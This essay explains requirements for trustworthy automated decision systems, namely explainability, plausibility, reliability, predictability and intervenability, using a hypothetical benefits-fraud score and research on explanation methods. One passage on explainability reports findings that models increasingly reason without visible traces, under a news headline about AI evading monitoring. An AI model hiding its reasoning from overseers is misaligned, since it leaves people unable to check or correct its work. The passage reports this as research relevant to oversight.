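# Requirements for Trustworthy Automated Decision Systems: Explainability, Plausibility, Reliability, Predictability and Intervenability

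## Automated decision systems and the five properties asked of them

An automated decision system is software, together with the rules and people around it, that makes a decision about a person or produces a score or recommendation used to make one. Public agencies use such systems to work out who qualifies for a benefit and whom to investigate for fraud. Banks use them to grant or refuse credit, and employers use them to screen job applicants. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that more than 60% of the US population lives where courts use risk scores in deciding what happens to defendants before trial. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) counts opacity, bias and discrimination among the risks of automated decision systems.

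Hofmann (2021) uses a wider definition from the legal scholar Rashida Richardson, which covers any software, system or process that aims to aid or replace human decision-making. Neither definition requires the software to be sophisticated. The iTnews article *OAIC calls on federal agencies to be transparent on ADM use* reports that government systems range from simple benefit calculators to machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past data. It also mentions Robodebt, the Australian welfare agency Centrelink's automated debt recovery scheme, which failed disastrously and led to a Royal Commission.

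Organisations have good reasons to adopt these systems. A standard score can structure complicated casework and reduce arbitrary differences between officials' decisions. Human decision-makers have biases too, so Castelluccia and Le Métayer (2019) argue in *Understanding algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the European Parliament, that the risk of discrimination with a system should be compared with the risk without it.

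### From a score to a consequence

A hypothetical benefits agency pays support to 100,000 people. Its software compares each recipient's file with past cases and produces a fraud score. The agency flags recipients whose scores exceed a threshold and stops their payments.

That short story contains several separate steps, and Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, give each of them a symbol. *X* is the information about a person, here the recipient's file. *Y* is the outcome that the organisation cares about but cannot yet observe. The model, in the narrow sense, is a function that estimates the second from the first:

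*R*(*X*) = E[*Y* | *X*]

The right-hand side is the expected value of *Y* for someone with file *X*. If *Y* is 1 for fraud and 0 for no fraud, the score is an estimated probability of fraud. The assessment, *Ŷ*, then sorts people into categories. It is 1 (flagged) if *R*(*X*) exceeds a threshold *t*, and 0 otherwise. In the example, the decision, *D*, is to stop the payment. *Z* stands for the change of policy an organisation makes when it introduces the software, including which cases the software covers and what staff may do in response to a score.

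Only *R* is a prediction. The agency chooses the threshold *t*, and if it lowers *t*, it will flag more people with the same model. The agency also chooses *D*, so it could respond to a flag by asking for payslips or visiting the recipient's home, and keep paying in the meantime. Two recipients with the same score could therefore be treated differently under different policies: one might lose a month's rent, while the other might spend half an hour filling in a form. An audit of the model alone would not detect this difference.

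How much this matters in practice is hard to measure, but evidence from education is suggestive. Liu and colleagues report that a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial, whereas an observational study of Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropout suggested weak effects or none. The students and study designs differed as well as the software, so comparing the two cannot show what caused the different results. A large employment pilot gives clearer evidence. Researchers randomly gave some caseworkers access to a tool that recommended a labour market programme for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers largely ignored it, so the recommendations had little chance to change anything, however good they were.

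### Full automation and decision support

In full automation, the system's output takes effect without a person intervening. For example, the benefits agency's software applies the threshold test overnight, and the payment fails to arrive in the morning. In decision support, a person receives the score and then decides. In *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, written for the French data protection authority, Barot (2024) describes decision support as a hybrid of computation and human judgment. Barot names people's bias towards trusting the system and the opacity of its suggestions as two obstacles to making it work.

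The distinction matters legally because European data protection law attaches special safeguards to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Most real systems are only partly automated, or at least their owners say they are. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, found that systems used in migration and asylum mostly assist officials rather than replace them.

Her opening example is a tool that the UK Home Office used on visa applications between 2015 and 2020. It sorted applicants into three risk levels, using nationality as one factor, and the level determined how closely officers scrutinised an application. Two campaigning organisations, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, challenged the tool as discriminatory. The Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Officers may well have made the final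 decisions themselves, but an officer told to scrutinise one group of applications more closely will find more problems in it, and those applicants had no way of knowing their risk level. The Home Office dropped the tool in August 2020, before the hearing, so no court ruled on the challenge. The full details of the algorithm remain unknown.

The Dutch childcare benefit scandal is the more serious case, and it shows that "decision support" can have high stakes. Palmiotto notes that this system, too, produced a risk assessment and did not make the decision itself. Yet thousands of families fell into debt over the accusations that followed, the authorities took more than a thousand children into care, and the government resigned in 2021.

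A person's involvement does not establish whether a system is decision support or full automation. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes processes in which software specifies a decision and people carry it out without question. If a clerk at the benefits agency confirms every flag in the queue, the system is nearly fully automated in practice, even if it is formally classed as decision support.

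### Decision subjects, deployers and reviewers

The decision subject is the person a decision concerns. In the example, each of the 100,000 recipients is a decision subject, including the many who never hear of the software because it never flags them. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system and is accountable for its decisions, which here is the agency.

The deployer often did not build the software. As Liu and colleagues note, many public bodies lack the data or staff to train a model, so they buy one from a vendor who developed it for another population or a somewhat different task. The vendor's performance figures may then be a poor guide to how the model performs locally, but the agency is still accountable for the payments it stops.

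A reviewer is someone whom the deployer assigns to check outputs and who can, at least formally, override them. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) states that human intervention requires a person with both the competence and the authority to change the output. A reviewer can easily have one without the other. A junior caseworker may see that a flag is mistaken but lack the power to lift it, while her manager has that power but never opens the file.

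Decision-makers and decision subjects are in very unequal positions. Liu and colleagues observe that decision-makers can act on a recommendation, whereas subjects can only respond, appeal or contest, and that there are usually far more subjects than decision-makers. Subjects may also not know that there is anything to contest. iTnews reported that the Australian information commissioner's office looked at 23 federal bodies and found only four that disclosed their use of automated decision-making through the official publication scheme, and none that had published a policy on how they used it.

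### Trusted and trustworthy

People can trust a system that is not trustworthy. In *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz* (trustworthy artificial intelligence), Schmid (2025) distinguishes trustworthiness, which is a property of the system, from trust, which people attribute to it. Ideally, people trust a system because it is trustworthy. But the influences on trust that Schmid lists include a person's education, their general inclination to trust and how human the system seems, none of which bears on whether a given recipient committed fraud.

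Herrmann calls trust that exceeds a system's actual reliability over-trust, and trust that falls short of it under-trust. Over-trust lets errors through. Under-trust can lead staff to recheck everything, which doubles their work, and they may discard good advice. A survey in which caseworkers express confidence in the fraud score is therefore evidence only of their trust. Determining whether the system is trustworthy requires examining the system itself, including the threshold, the policy and the reviewers as well as the model.

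Some requirements for a trustworthy system are non-technical, meaning that nobody can meet or verify them through the software alone, because they depend on people, rules, authority or resources. For example, a programmer can add a button that restores a stopped payment, but the agency's management and budget determine whether a caseworker has permission to press it and enough time to read the file first.

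Schmid makes a similar division among the seven requirements for trustworthy AI that an expert group drew up for the European Commission in 2019. Researchers have developed specific AI methods for four of them (human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and non-discrimination). Privacy and data quality are partly legal matters, and accountability is entirely one. Social and environmental well-being depends on how the system fits into its surroundings. Schmid calls the division rough. Human oversight, for example, requires a person to do the overseeing as well as methods to support it. Castelluccia and Le Métayer likewise call technical solutions necessary but unable to solve all the problems by themselves.

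### The five properties

Five properties bear on whether an automated decision system deserves trust. Each raises its own question about the benefits agency.

1. Explainability is the degree to which someone can give the reasons for a system's output in a form that a particular audience understands. Can the agency tell a recipient why the software flagged her?
2. Plausibility is the degree to which a decision, or an explanation of it, makes sense to someone who knows the subject matter. Would an experienced fraud investigator, reading the same file, find the flag sensible?
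3. Reliability is the degree to which a system performs its intended function correctly and consistently under the conditions of its use. Do the flags fall on people who committed fraud, and will they still do so next year?
4. Predictability is the degree to which people can foresee what a system will decide and when it is likely to be wrong. Could a recipient who is about to take a weekend job work out beforehand whether declaring it will get her flagged?
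5. Intervenability is the practical possibility for people to stop, change or reverse a system's decision. Can anyone restore a wrongly stopped payment before the rent falls due?

The five properties come from separate fields. Explainability and much of the discussion of plausibility come from research on explainable AI. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a paper on the explanations that language models generate for their own outputs, warns that a highly plausible explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Safety engineers have long studied reliability, and they are also interested in predictability, in the sense of whether operators can foresee a failure. Intervenability comes from data protection law and administrative law, which governs how public authorities make decisions. It requires that a person be able to step in and that a citizen be able to challenge the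 result.

Existing lists only partly overlap with this one. The European expert group's seven requirements cover explainability under transparency, reliability under robustness, and intervenability under human oversight, but list neither plausibility nor predictability separately. Schmid's chapter instead includes predictability among the system features that influence people's trust. Thomas Bolander, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Denmark, had given predictability the same standing as explainability in 2019, when he warned that automating human cognitive tasks risks losing both.

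### Why explanation came first

In the later 2010s, though, explanation became the leading demand, partly because deep learning, which trains neural networks of many layers on large amounts of data, produced accurate predictions in ways that people could not follow. In 2018 *Computer says no*, an essay from the Royal Society of Arts (RSA) in London, described the explainable alternatives as far less accurate, so deployers seemed to have to choose between accurate predictions and intelligible ones. The essay based its case for explanation on a principle older than computers, that people should be able to challenge a decision they think is wrong when it seriously affects their lives.

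The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 added to the demand for explainability. Its preamble mentions a right to an explanation, and scholars soon began arguing over whether any such right was binding. According to *AI Explainability Reconstructed* (2023), machine learning developers took up the idea under heavy pressure to build trust in their systems. By 2019 the principle that such systems should be explainable was widespread. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, found versions of it at Microsoft, Google and the World Economic Forum and in the EU's draft ethics guidelines.

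People want explanations for different purposes. *Notice and Explanation*, a White House document from the Biden administration, mentions correcting errors, contesting decisions and letting experts check that a recommendation is reasonable before they act on it. These purposes concern reliability, intervenability and plausibility respectively. An explanation may help with all three, depending on who receives it and what they can do next. *Human-centric Explanation Facilities*, a thesis on users without technical training, reports the complaint that researchers were writing explanations for other machine learning experts. *AI Explainability Reconstructed* expresses doubt that explanation techniques can close the accountability gap that opens when decisions pass from people to machines.

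## What explainability provides and what it leaves out

Suppose the benefits agency's software flags Maria, a recipient who works part time, and the agency stops her payment. Maria, her caseworker, an outside auditor and the developer who trained the model all want to know why, but for different reasons. Maria has to decide whether to object before her rent is due. The caseworker wants to know whether the flag is consistent with Maria's file. The auditor is looking for a pattern across thousands of flags, and the developer is looking for a bug. Statistics that satisfy the developer may be useless to Maria.

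Explainability is relative to an audience and a purpose. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as information that contributes to a member of some target group understanding some matter, in a given context and with a given goal. Some earlier researchers required the information to make any member of the group understand. Leue and colleagues prefer the weaker "contributes" because one message is seldom enough, and people usually reach understanding by asking further questions. Under this definition, almost any true detail about the software could count as an explanation, so they propose adding a requirement that explanations be correct and good.

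The purposes of explanations can also conflict. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) lists five: getting people to accept a system, justifying a single decision, exposing faulty reasoning in a single case, improving the model, and learning about the world or the business. An agency that wants its caseworkers to accept the fraud score may choose explanations that reassure them, which gives them less reason to look for mistakes.

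### Whole models and single decisions

A global explanation describes how a model behaves across everyone it scores, and a local explanation describes one output, such as Maria's flag. An auditor who suspects that the software penalises foreign-born recipients needs a global explanation, while Maria needs a local one. Neither can replace the other. For example, a factor that affects only a few hundred of the 100,000 recipients will look trivial in a global summary, yet it may be the whole reason for one person's flag.

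Some models are simple enough to read. The agency could use a points table, for instance, that gives two points for each late income report and three points if declared earnings are lower than the rent, and flags a case at ten points. Maria has sent in four reports late and earns less than her rent, so she has eleven points and can check the sum by hand. Here the explanation is the model itself, which guarantees faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. Maria may still not understand it. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) points out that lay people may need help even with models that experts classify as interpretable. A points table with 200 rows would be an example.

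Nobody can read a large neural network in this way, so developers run a second algorithm that produces an explanation afterwards, or "post hoc". Martens and colleagues find it ironic that the usual remedy for a complex model is to add another complex method. The need for explanations dates back at least to the 1970s, when the medical program MYCIN already had a substantial explanation component. By the 1990s, researchers were working on ways to understand neural networks.

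Many of today's post hoc methods are model-agnostic, meaning they work on any model because they only feed it inputs and observe the outputs. Feature attribution and counterfactual explanation are the two that matter most for decision subjects.

### Two explanations of one flag

Suppose the agency's model scores recipients using only their number of late income reports in the past year and their declared monthly earnings. Maria has four late reports and declares £300. Her score is 0.40, and the agency flags anyone above 0.30.

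Feature attribution divides the score among the facts that went into it. The best-known method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. The software first keeps part of Maria's file, fills in the rest from other recipients' files, and averages the resulting scores.

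| Taken from Maria's file | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.04 |
| Late reports only | 0.16 |
| Declared earnings only | 0.08 |
| Both | 0.40 |

It then adds Maria's facts one at a time, in every possible order. If the late reports come first, they raise the score from 0.04 to 0.16, a contribution of 0.12, and the earnings then add 0.24. If the earnings come first, they add only 0.04, and the late reports add 0.32. The attribution for each fact is its average contribution over the two orders:

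Late reports: (0.12 + 0.32) / 2 = 0.22

Declared earnings: (0.24 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.14

The attributions are additive, so the starting average plus the two attributions gives Maria's score: 0.04 + 0.22 + 0.14 = 0.40. A fact that lowered the score would have a negative attribution. The agency can now tell Maria that her late reports raised her score more than her earnings did.

That statement depends on the agency's choice to compare Maria with all other recipients, a choice she cannot see. If the agency had compared her only with recipients who also declare £300, her earnings would have contributed zero, because swapping her earnings for theirs would change nothing. The model and the score would be the same in both cases.

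A counterfactual explanation starts from the result Maria would have preferred. The software copies her file, changes one or more entries, runs the model again and keeps the versions that score 0.30 or less. Suppose it finds three:

- With two late reports instead of four, the score is 0.28.
- With declared earnings of £450 instead of £300, it is 0.29.
- With three late reports and earnings of £400, it is 0.28.

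The usual practice is to report the version closest to the real file, but which version is closest depends on how many pounds of earnings the agency counts as equal to one late report. If it counts one late report as £50, the first version is closest, and the letter will read, "Had you sent in two reports late rather than four, we would not have flagged you." If it counts one late report as £100, the second version is closest, and the letter will be about her earnings.

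The letter about late reports could be very useful to Maria. If she posted two of them on time and the agency's mailroom took two weeks to log them, she now knows which error to contest and that correcting it would remove the flag. The letter about earnings is less useful, because she did earn £300 and declaring £450 would be a false statement to the agency.

The earnings letter also shows a confusion that Martens and colleagues warn about, between why a system refused someone credit and why that person is a poor credit risk. Models often rely on proxies, which are facts that tend to accompany the outcome without causing it. Maria's two explanations describe how the model responds to her file and are not evidence that she committed fraud.

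Both explanations also leave out the agency's own choices. They show why the score was 0.40, but not why the agency set the threshold at 0.30 or why it stops payments before asking the recipient any questions.

### Six types of explanation

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes a much broader view of what an explanation should contain. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes six types. Applied to Maria, they would look roughly like this:

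| Type | What Maria would learn | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Why her file led to a flag, in plain language | The model |
| Responsibility | Who built and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review | The organisation |
| Data | Which records about her the software used, and which past cases it learned from | Her file and the training data |
| Fairness | What the agency did to prevent bias, and whether it treated her like similar people | Both the model and the organisation |
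| Safety and performance | How accurate the system was in tests, and how the agency monitors it | Both the model and the organisation |
| Impact | What a flag can do to her, and how the agency considered this beforehand | The organisation |

Attribution and counterfactual methods mostly support rationale explanations, but they can also contribute to fairness explanations. The ICO suggests using counterfactuals to test whether someone with similar characteristics but a different ethnicity or gender would have received the same decision. The rest of the information must come from the agency's records and staff.

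The guidance also separates outcome-based explanations, which concern a particular decision, from process-based ones, which show that the organisation designed and used the system responsibly. The ICO describes the responsibility explanation as, strictly speaking, "entirely process-based", and the impact explanation is mostly process-based too. Where a person plays a meaningful part in the decision, the organisation should also explain how and why that person reached a judgment with the software's help. If Maria's caseworker confirmed the flag, only the caseworker can explain that judgment.

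The ICO wrote the guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and published it in May 2020 (Hackston, 2021, *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI'*). It sets out good practice and is not a statutory code. The ICO is reviewing it because of changes in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

A weakness of process explanations is that the agency writes them about itself. A well-drafted account of how carefully it tested for bias may reassure Maria without helping her show that her flag is wrong. She would probably find the dates on which the agency logged her reports more useful.

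### The case against explanations for decision subjects

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, start from the reasons why law requires officials to explain themselves. They find four purposes:

1. Having to give reasons makes for better and more just decisions, because an official who must write them down works more slowly and carefully.
2. Reasons support due process, since a person who knows the grounds for a decision can rebut them and judge whether an appeal is worthwhile.
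3. Reasons show respect for the people involved as autonomous agents, even when no appeal is possible.
4. Reasons strengthen the authority of the decision-maker, because people accept decisions more readily when someone has justified them.

They argue that the explanations current methods give decision subjects fail to serve the first three purposes and serve the fourth too well.

They argue that giving reasons improves decisions by putting pressure on the person deciding. A judge worries about reputation, colleagues and the court of appeal, but software does not, and an explanation that a second algorithm produces after the score cannot have made the scoring more careful. In support, they note that jurors do not have to give reasons, and suggest that this is because deliberation already restrains each juror's judgment.

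This is convincing for the score but less so for the system as a whole. Managers at the agency chose the threshold and the policy of stopping payments, and a duty to defend those choices in writing might well make them more careful. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues mention a possible effect on designers and deployers, but expect it to be weak and leave it for further study. A duty to give reasons can also influence caseworkers when the system supports their decisions.

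Their objection on due process is more practical. Methods such as SHAP produce rough approximations that an expert can use as clues for further investigation. Developers wanted such clues to find faults in their own models, and the methods still suit that purpose best. A lay person will understand little of a chart of feature contributions, and some people struggle even with an ordinary bar chart. Someone would have to explain the chart to Maria, who would then be trusting that person rather than the explanation the method produced.

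Wasserman Rozen and colleagues rely on published literature here and did not test explanations on lay people. State and colleagues did test explanations directly, but on experts who work on law and AI. They showed the experts several kinds of explanation of an automated credit decision, collected nine valid questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information. Their views on whether the explanations complied with data protection law were mixed, and depended on how far an explanation would let people exercise their rights. The study cannot show how common the difficulty is, because it had few participants and the researchers chose them deliberately. Still, most benefit recipients would probably not do better than specialists with the same material.

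Martens and colleagues add two faults that would matter even to an expert reader. The first is instability. Ten facts can be tried in 3,628,800 orders, so the software usually works from a random sample of orders, and two runs on the same file and the same model can name different factors as important. The second is selectivity. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a rejected applicant what income, job tenure and loan size would have changed the result, but withholds the fact that she would also have got the loan if she had been a man. These credit examples illustrate the faults but don't measure how often they occur.

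The argument about respect for persons is the least developed. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues ask whether something that is not an agent can acknowledge a person's agency, but leave the question outside the scope of their paper. They say more about authority, citing research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. They also cite a survey of hundreds of papers on explanation methods, which found that work on explanations meant to increase trust or to persuade had risen sharply, while work on explanations meant to show how a system operates had levelled off or declined. The survey's data end in 2017, and Wasserman Rozen and colleagues only assume that the trend has continued.

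### How far better methods would help

One reply is that these are faults of particular methods, which researchers can fix or replace. Martens and colleagues are sympathetic to this view. Despite their warnings, they call explanations vital, and one of their examples shows how a change of method can help. A rejected loan applicant receives a list of the 100 most important features, but a counterfactual explanation would have told her that another $200 of income was enough for approval.

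When an explanation is unstable because it relies on sampling, the software can try more orderings of the inputs until the result settles, though this takes more computing time. A points table needs no sampling. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has long urged people to use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Any loss of accuracy will vary from case to case, and an agency can measure it by building both kinds of model and comparing them.

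Explainability partly overcomes inaccessibility. Most people can understand "two reports late rather than four", but such a short sentence leaves out a great deal, and the experts in the study by State and colleagues also complained of missing information. Systems built on language models can write fluent explanations of any length, but fluency is not evidence that an explanation is faithful, and the models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how they reach their answers. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that take strong students about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had managed only problems that take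 about 6 minutes.

Selectivity is harder to fix. All three of Maria's counterfactuals are true, and a better algorithm would still find all three. At present the agency chooses which to send her, and its interests may conflict with hers. Sending all three would help Maria, but it would also help people who are committing fraud. Martens and colleagues describe a card company whose explanations reveal that it treats round amounts as suspicious, so fraudsters start avoiding them. An agency could reasonably refuse to publish its fraud criteria for this reason, but it could just as easily give the same reason for hiding a criterion it would be embarrassed to defend. Telling these cases apart requires an outsider with access to the model. Martens and colleagues favour legal proposals that would require developers of explanation methods to disclose the risks to regulators in advance.

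Wasserman Rozen and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which identifies the main factors behind a decision, from a justification, which gives grounds for thinking the decision right. However much explanation methods improve, they will not provide a justification. SHAP can establish that Maria's late reports added 0.22 to her score, but the agency would still have to decide whether four late reports are a good enough reason to stop someone's rent money, even if every recipient could read the model.

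## What makes a decision plausible

A decision is plausible if it fits what an informed person knows about the case. Suppose an experienced fraud investigator reads Maria's file, which shows four late income reports and earnings below her rent. He has seen that combination before in people who declared only part of their cash wages, so the flag makes sense to him.

The word means something weaker when applied to an explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* describes a plausible explanation as one that appears convincing or matches human reasoning. Lawyers also use the term "plausibility check" for a duty to test advice before acting on it, which German law imposes on company directors. The three uses are easy to confuse. A caseworker might read a convincing explanation of Maria's flag, conclude that the flag fits her file, and record that she has checked it without opening the file.

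Plausibility also depends on who is judging. *From Plausible to Actionable* gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a lay reader even though a doctor would spot the flawed reasoning. Experts can disagree too, since there may be several valid ways to explain one decision. An investigator who knows that the agency's mailroom logs letters two weeks late will find Maria's flag less plausible than a colleague who doesn't.

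### Plausible, correct, faithful and justified

Maria's flag could be plausible but incorrect, because many honest people send in reports late and earn less than their rent. Whether the flag is correct depends on what she did, and the investigator's experience is only indirect evidence of that.

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the software actually relied on. If the agency's letter said that the software flagged Maria because people in her trade often work for cash, the investigator might well accept this, but the explanation would be unfaithful because the software uses only her late reports and her declared earnings. If a model relied on the typeface of recipients' letters, an explanation that mentioned the typeface would be faithful, even though everyone would find it absurd. It would also be valuable because it would show that the model was bad.

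Even if the flag were correct and its explanation faithful, the agency would still have to justify stopping Maria's rent money without first asking her any questions.

### When surprising answers are right

Plausible answers can be wrong and implausible ones right. There are real cases of all four combinations:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | A model's finding that high levels of urea in the blood raise a pneumonia patient's risk of dying | Physicists' own solutions to several research problems |
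| **Implausible** | An AI agent's answers to those problems, which contradicted the physicists | A model's finding that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying, if a hospital uses it to decide whom to admit |

The two medical cases come from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about the patient a weight. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk.

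The project also tried a method that produced readable rules, and one of these rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Caruana and colleagues call this counterintuitive, but it was a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had relied on the rule to turn asthmatic patients away, they would have lost the intensive care that lowered their risk.

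The error was detectable because the model displayed the rule and its readers knew enough to find it odd. The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, but nobody could see it in them. The researchers knew ways to repair a network for asthma, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment and so looked safe to send home. The project went ahead with logistic regression, in which correcting the asthma error meant changing one weight.

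Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on the records of 14,199 patients from the same project. Its findings on blood urea and cancer agreed with medical knowledge. It also learned the asthma pattern again, along with two similar patterns in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death. The original study had noticed the asthma pattern because it seemed absurd, but had not recognised the other two. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these had the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, and recommended further investigation.

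Whether the asthma rule is wrong depends on how it is used. In his 2022 talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana described the unrepaired model as good for health insurers but not for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how patients will fare under the care they normally get, and asthmatics do well under that care, so the rule is correct for the insurer even though it is implausible.

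The physics cases are more recent. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems, which specialists supplied along with the solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The best AI agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and could search the web, solved 49. Its score looked lower at first because several more of its answers disagreed with the specialists'. When the specialists rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own work, and every corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

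The grading compared numbers, so nobody had first read Astra's answers and judged them absurd. They were implausible in the sense that they contradicted what the best-informed person believed. A caseworker is in that person's position when their reading of a file disagrees with a score. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also reports that regrading by experts exposed faulty evaluations, so the physicists' mistakes were not isolated.

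Models also make plausible errors. According to *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), stronger models sometimes give a familiar textbook result instead of the one requested. A reader who only partly remembers the textbook is likely to accept that answer.

Disagreement between an expert and a machine is therefore a reason to recheck both. In physics, redoing the calculation can settle the disagreement, whereas an investigator who doubts Maria's flag has to find payslips and postmarks. But if a specialist and Astra had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and nobody would have rechecked them.

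### Convincing explanations and wrong answers

An explanation should help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* with people who could follow an explanation but mostly could not check the answer themselves. They recruited high school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges.

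Each participant judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, of which four were right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the software drew the other four at random. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment, so they had a reason to pay attention. Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people at random to each of five conditions:

- The answer alone.
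- The answer with R1's full reasoning trace, the working that the model writes out before it answers.
- The answer with a summary of that trace by another model.
- The answer with an argument that it was correct.
- The answer with arguments both for and against it.

A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments afterwards. It received the problem and R1's answer, and in the one-sided condition it was told to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

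| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | (none shown) |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

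The one-sided argument got the best ratings, but the people who read it caught the fewest wrong answers. They caught 42%, compared with about 46% among people who saw no explanation and 53% among those who read both sides. The rating question asked whether the explanation helped participants understand how the model reached its answer. The arguments could not have shown them that, because a second model wrote them without seeing R1's working. The trace, which R1 produced while working towards its answer, received the lowest ratings.

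In Palod and colleagues' study, a one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by almost 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 4, so overall judgment improved a little. This supports a milder claim than their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. They measure false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3% against 43.9% with the one-sided argument. For someone in Maria's position, though, the share of wrong decisions that people accept matters more, and it was highest with the one-sided argument.

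The samples are also small. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the 4-point difference amounts to four answers and could easily be chance. The 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments is less than twice its standard error, which is about 7 points if the judgments were independent. The main results are reported without significance tests. Two-sided arguments look promising, but the experiment doesn't establish how well they work. An exam problem also isn't much like a benefit claim, where the reader may have a file to compare with the explanation.

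A feeling of understanding was a poor guide to whether an answer was correct, at least for reasoning traces. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. With one-sided arguments, however, participants who found them helpful made better judgments than those who did not, so convincing explanations do not always do harm.

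### Training a model to look right

Developers can also train a model to give plausible explanations, in the hope that a model whose explanations point to the proper evidence will learn to use that evidence. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this on networks that classify pictures of clothing. They pasted each garment onto a photograph and added a shortcut: a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background, or a tint over the whole picture. In the most extreme version, the shortcut matched the correct label in 95% of the training images, so a network could do well without using the garment.

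Dembinsky and colleagues then compared two kinds of remedy. The first used an explanation, a map of the pixels that most influenced the output, and penalised the network whenever the map included pixels outside the garment. The second changed the training data, for example by adding pictures with everything but the garment masked out. For the test, they assigned the shortcuts at random, so relying on them no longer helped the network.

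Penalising the explanations mostly improved the explanations themselves. It raised the share of the map that fell on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Changing the data raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. It worked best against the coloured squares and the strongly matched backgrounds, which masking removes cleanly, and less well against the tint, which also covers the garment.

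Faithfulness did not reliably improve when accuracy or reliance on the garment did. With the strongest background shortcut, training on masked pictures made the network more accurate and more dependent on the garment, yet faithfulness scores fell under all six explanation methods in the study. Some networks without any remedy had highly faithful explanations that highlighted the coloured square, because those networks used the square.

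These pictures are artificial, and the experimenters could measure the shortcuts because they had planted them. Dembinsky and colleagues accept that training on explanations can help when the evidence people mark as relevant really does cause the outcome. In fraud detection, nobody can mark the legitimate evidence as they could outline an object in a picture. An agency that penalised its model until postcodes disappeared from the explanations might send better letters while its scores still depended on postcodes.

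### The director's duty to check

German company law has had to decide what a person must do before relying on advice that they could not have produced themselves. In the ISION judgment of September 2011, the Federal Court of Justice set out when a director who lacks expertise may rely on an outside adviser. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, list three conditions:

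1. The adviser must be independent and qualified for the question.
2. The director must describe the company's situation fully and hand over the necessary documents.
3. The director must subject the advice to a careful plausibility check.

A director who skips any of these breaches the duty of care and may have to compensate the company for its losses. Delaware law, which governs many American companies, has a comparable rule that protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert chosen with reasonable care, if they reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence.

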